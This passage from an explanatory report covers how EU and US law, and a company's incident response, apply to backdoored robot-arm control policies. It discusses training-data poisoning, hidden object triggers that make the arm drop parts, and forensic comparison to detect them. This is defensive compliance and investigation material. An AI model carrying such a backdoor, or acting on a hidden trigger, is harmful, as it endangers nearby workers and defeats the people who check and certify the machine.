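| EU Machinery Regulation | From 20 January 2027 | Yes, if safety depends on the policy |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Reporting since 11 September 2026, most other duties from 11 December 2027 | Yes for an altered update, less clearly for altered training data |
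| EU AI Act, high-risk rules for products | From 2 August 2028, with separate rules for machinery due by the same date | Yes, but only in high-risk systems |
| US workplace safety law | Now | Only as part of a general duty |
| US medical device law | Now | Yes, in general terms |

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, requires control systems to withstand "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts from third parties". Manufacturers must also protect any software and data that the machine needs to meet the safety requirements. At the bench, a manufacturer would struggle to justify excluding the policy on the grounds that separate safety functions limit the arm. The Regulation also requires control systems to prevent a machine from dropping what it holds, and without an interlock on the gripper,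 only the policy prevents this.

The wording fits tampering with a finished robot better than it fits altering training data. A manufacturer could claim that an attack on the training data was not reasonably foreseeable, but the published experiments make that claim harder to defend.

It is also unclear how the Regulation applies in homes. It excludes household appliances covered by EU rules for electrical or radio equipment, and a humanoid that does chores might count as one.

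The AI Act deals with the problem more directly, as Article 15 requires providers of high-risk systems to address attacks on training data and pretrained components. But the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since 27 July, stopped these rules from applying directly to machinery. The European Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. Medical robots remain under the AI Act.

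Even then, the bench policy may not count as high-risk. An AI system in a machine is high-risk only if it is a safety component and the machine needs an independent assessment. The policy is probably a safety component, because the Omnibus includes any AI system whose failure would endanger health and safety. But the Machinery Regulation requires an independent assessment only for certain machines, and it lists learning systems only if they perform a safety function. The bench arm uses conventional systems for its safety functions, so it may not need the assessment.

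Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* calls the period until 2028 a "two-year limbo" and argues that technical standards can't create protections that the law doesn't guarantee. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), by EUROGIP, a French organisation that follows workplace risks in Europe, is less critical. It describes the change as a reorganisation of duties and notes that the general safety requirements still apply, but adds that the effect will depend on what the Commission writes. The requirement to withstand malicious attempts partly covers compromised policies from January.

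The gap is wider for policy suppliers. The AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system and its model supplier to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs. The Commission does not have to carry this duty over to machinery, so an integrator still has to get provenance records through the contract.

The Cyber Resilience Act covers most connected products sold in the EU, but not medical devices. From December 2027, manufacturers will have to protect programs and data against unauthorised changes and check third-party components, including free ones. These duties clearly apply to an altered update. A backdoor created through altered demonstrations is harder to classify, because an attacker can use it without breaking into the product.

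US workplace law has no specific standard for robots, but employers have a general duty to keep workplaces free of recognised hazards that are likely to cause death or serious harm. An arm that can crush a hand is a recognised hazard whatever controls it, but whether a hidden trigger would count is less certain. Automation World's *A3 Updates Industrial Robot Safety Standards* (2025) describes R15.06 as the US adoption of ISO 10218. R15.06 is voluntary, but OSHA can use such standards as evidence that an industry recognises a hazard.

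US law requires makers of medical devices that can connect to the internet to have a plan for finding and fixing security weaknesses and to list the software components. An altered policy is a security weakness in this sense. But the list doesn't necessarily show who recorded the demonstrations, so a hospital should ask the maker for that information separately.

### When a new policy needs a new assessment

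A retrained policy is the hardest case because the robot looks the same and the company may install a new version every month. Under the Machinery Regulation, a change is a "substantial modification" only if it meets three conditions:

- The manufacturer did not foresee or plan it.
- It creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk.
- It requires new guards or protective devices that involve modifying the safety control system, or new measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough.

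A software change can count as a substantial modification. A company that makes one takes on the manufacturer's duties for the affected machine, including a new conformity assessment, but someone who modifies their own robot at home does not.

| Change at the bench | Substantial modification? | Reason to check it anyway |
|---|---|---|
| The manufacturer's planned update for the same task | Probably not | It could contain a hidden change |
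| The company retrains the policy to hand over 4 kg parts | Possibly not, if a lower speed limit is enough | At 0.14 m/s, the calculated force on a trapped hand rises from 133 to 143 N, above the 140 N limit |
| The company retrains the arm to fetch parts from behind the worker, and connects a new scanner to the safety controller | Probably | The arm now passes people in a new place |

The heavier part increases the risk, but lowering a speed setting doesn't add a guard or protective device, so the change may not count as substantial under the legal definition. ISO 10218-2 is a better guide. Hartmann and colleagues report that the standard's list of tasks to consider in a risk assessment has grown from 10 to 22 and now includes application changes and software integration.

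The definition also fits secret alterations poorly. An attacker who adds a backdoor may well carry out a substantial modification, which would legally make the attacker the manufacturer but do little to help an injured worker.

A company should treat every change to the weights as a change to the application. For a routine update, it can check the file's signature, compare the new policy with the old one and repeat the acceptance test. It should repeat the full risk assessment if the new policy changes the arm's path, speed, load or tools, or brings the arm near different people. It should do the same if it can't establish where the weights came from.

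Medical robots have a different threshold. Under the European Union's transitional rules, a type of high-risk robot on the market before August 2028 doesn't have to meet the new AI requirements until its design changes significantly. This gives the maker a reason to describe a retrained policy as a minor change. In the United States, a maker can ask the FDA to approve a plan for making and testing future changes. If the FDA approves it, the maker can retrain the policy within that plan without a new application.

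### Who pays for the gap

Retesting costs money even if nothing is wrong. Trying 200 objects at the bench takes five hours, so testing monthly updates would take 60 hours a year. If the company retrains the policy itself, it pays for the retesting. The publisher of a free model usually owes the company nothing, but if a supplier sends the updates, the contract should state who pays for retesting and for lost production after a bad update.

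Injured people have a separate claim under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. The directive treats software as a product, and it doesn't reduce a manufacturer's liability for a defective product when an attacker also contributed to the injury. Free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity is exempt. The directive doesn't compensate companies for lost production.

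Social Europe argues that responsibility for new technology at work should stay with upstream companies. That is fair if a supplier delivered an altered policy, since the employer had little chance of finding the backdoor, but less fair if the employer let anyone on its staff edit the demonstrations.

### A response plan

Suppose the bench arm opens its gripper too early and a part breaks the worker's toe. The company hasn't yet installed the shelf, and nine other arms run the same weights. It should respond in this order:

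1. **Free and treat anyone hurt.** A colleague presses the emergency stop and helps the worker away from the bench. If the arm had pinned someone, releasing the pressure would come first.
2. **Put the robot in its chosen safe state.** The arm stays still, and nobody resets it to finish the batch.
3. **Isolate the robot.** A technician disconnects the network but leaves the policy's computer on, because turning it off could erase evidence from its memory.
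4. **Stop every robot with the same weights.** An altered update can affect them all at once. Stopping the nine other arms costs 1,080 handovers an hour, so the company should decide in advance who has the authority to do it.
5. **Preserve the evidence.** The technician copies the model file, logs, camera images and safety settings, and records checksums. Someone also photographs the bench before anyone tidies it, because the trigger could be a mug or a strip of tape.
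6. **Report the incident.** The company tells the robot maker, the integrator and the policy's suppliers the same day, as well as any authority it has to notify.
7. **Restore a trusted version.** The company installs an offline copy from before the suspected alteration. If the pretrained model is under suspicion, every version built on it is too, and people may have to hand over the parts themselves for a while.
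8. **Validate again before restarting.** The tests use a dummy and include every object that was on the bench. One arm restarts before the others.

Preserving the evidence comes before restoring the policy because installing a clean version can overwrite the altered one. The other steps can overlap if enough people are available. For example, one person can stop the other arms while another gives first aid.

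Who has to report, and how quickly, depends on the injury and the country. A US employer must tell OSHA about a death within 8 hours, and about an amputation, the loss of an eye or an admission to hospital for treatment within 24 hours. It doesn't have to report a broken toe treated without admission. When a medical device is involved, a US hospital must report a death to the FDA and the manufacturer, and a serious injury to the manufacturer, within ten working days. Employers in the EU follow national rules.

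The EU Machinery Regulation requires manufacturers to inform national authorities immediately if they have reason to believe that a dangerous machine is non-compliant. The EU Cyber Resilience Act already requires them to send an early warning within 24 hours of learning about a severe security incident or an actively exploited vulnerability. The Act doesn't place this duty on employers, but the manufacturer may not know about an incident until the employer reports it.

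### Telling a compromise from an ordinary fault

Investigators should first check in the logs whether the policy commanded the gripper to open. If it didn't, the cause is probably the gripper, its air supply or the controller, though an intruder may still have compromised the controller. If it did, they can compare the installed policy with a clean copy by running both on the images, instruction and arm positions recorded during the incident. They should repeat the comparison perhaps 20 times.

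| Finding | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The installed file differs from the approved one | An unrecorded update, a damaged file or tampering |
| Both policies open the gripper | A weakness in the model, an adversarial input, or a backdoor that both inherited |
| Only the installed policy does, whatever is on the bench | A bad update, or a change that needs no trigger |
| Only the installed policy does, and only with one object in view | Probably a backdoor |

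A pattern across several incidents is also useful evidence. If a yellow mug is in view during 1% of handovers, there is a one-in-a-million chance that it will be in view during all of three unrelated faults. Checking 200 objects makes a coincidence more likely, but if each appears that rarely, the chance that any of them is in view during all three faults is still at most 0.02%.

Finding a trigger doesn't prove that someone intended harm. If the staff happened to record several bad releases on a day when the mug was on the bench, the policy could have learned the connection by accident. Records of who made and edited those demonstrations are better evidence of intent than the policy's weights. The robot should stay out of service in either case, because a dropped part is just as dangerous when the trigger is accidental.

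The investigation also depends on logs that the law may not guarantee. The Machinery Regulation requires machines to collect evidence of changes to their software, and to keep a record of safety software versions for five years after each upload. However, a manufacturer might not classify the policy as safety software, and the version records exist only to show authorities that the machine complies. If an employer wants to be able to investigate an injury, its contract should give it the right to its own copies of the records and require every version of the weights to be kept.
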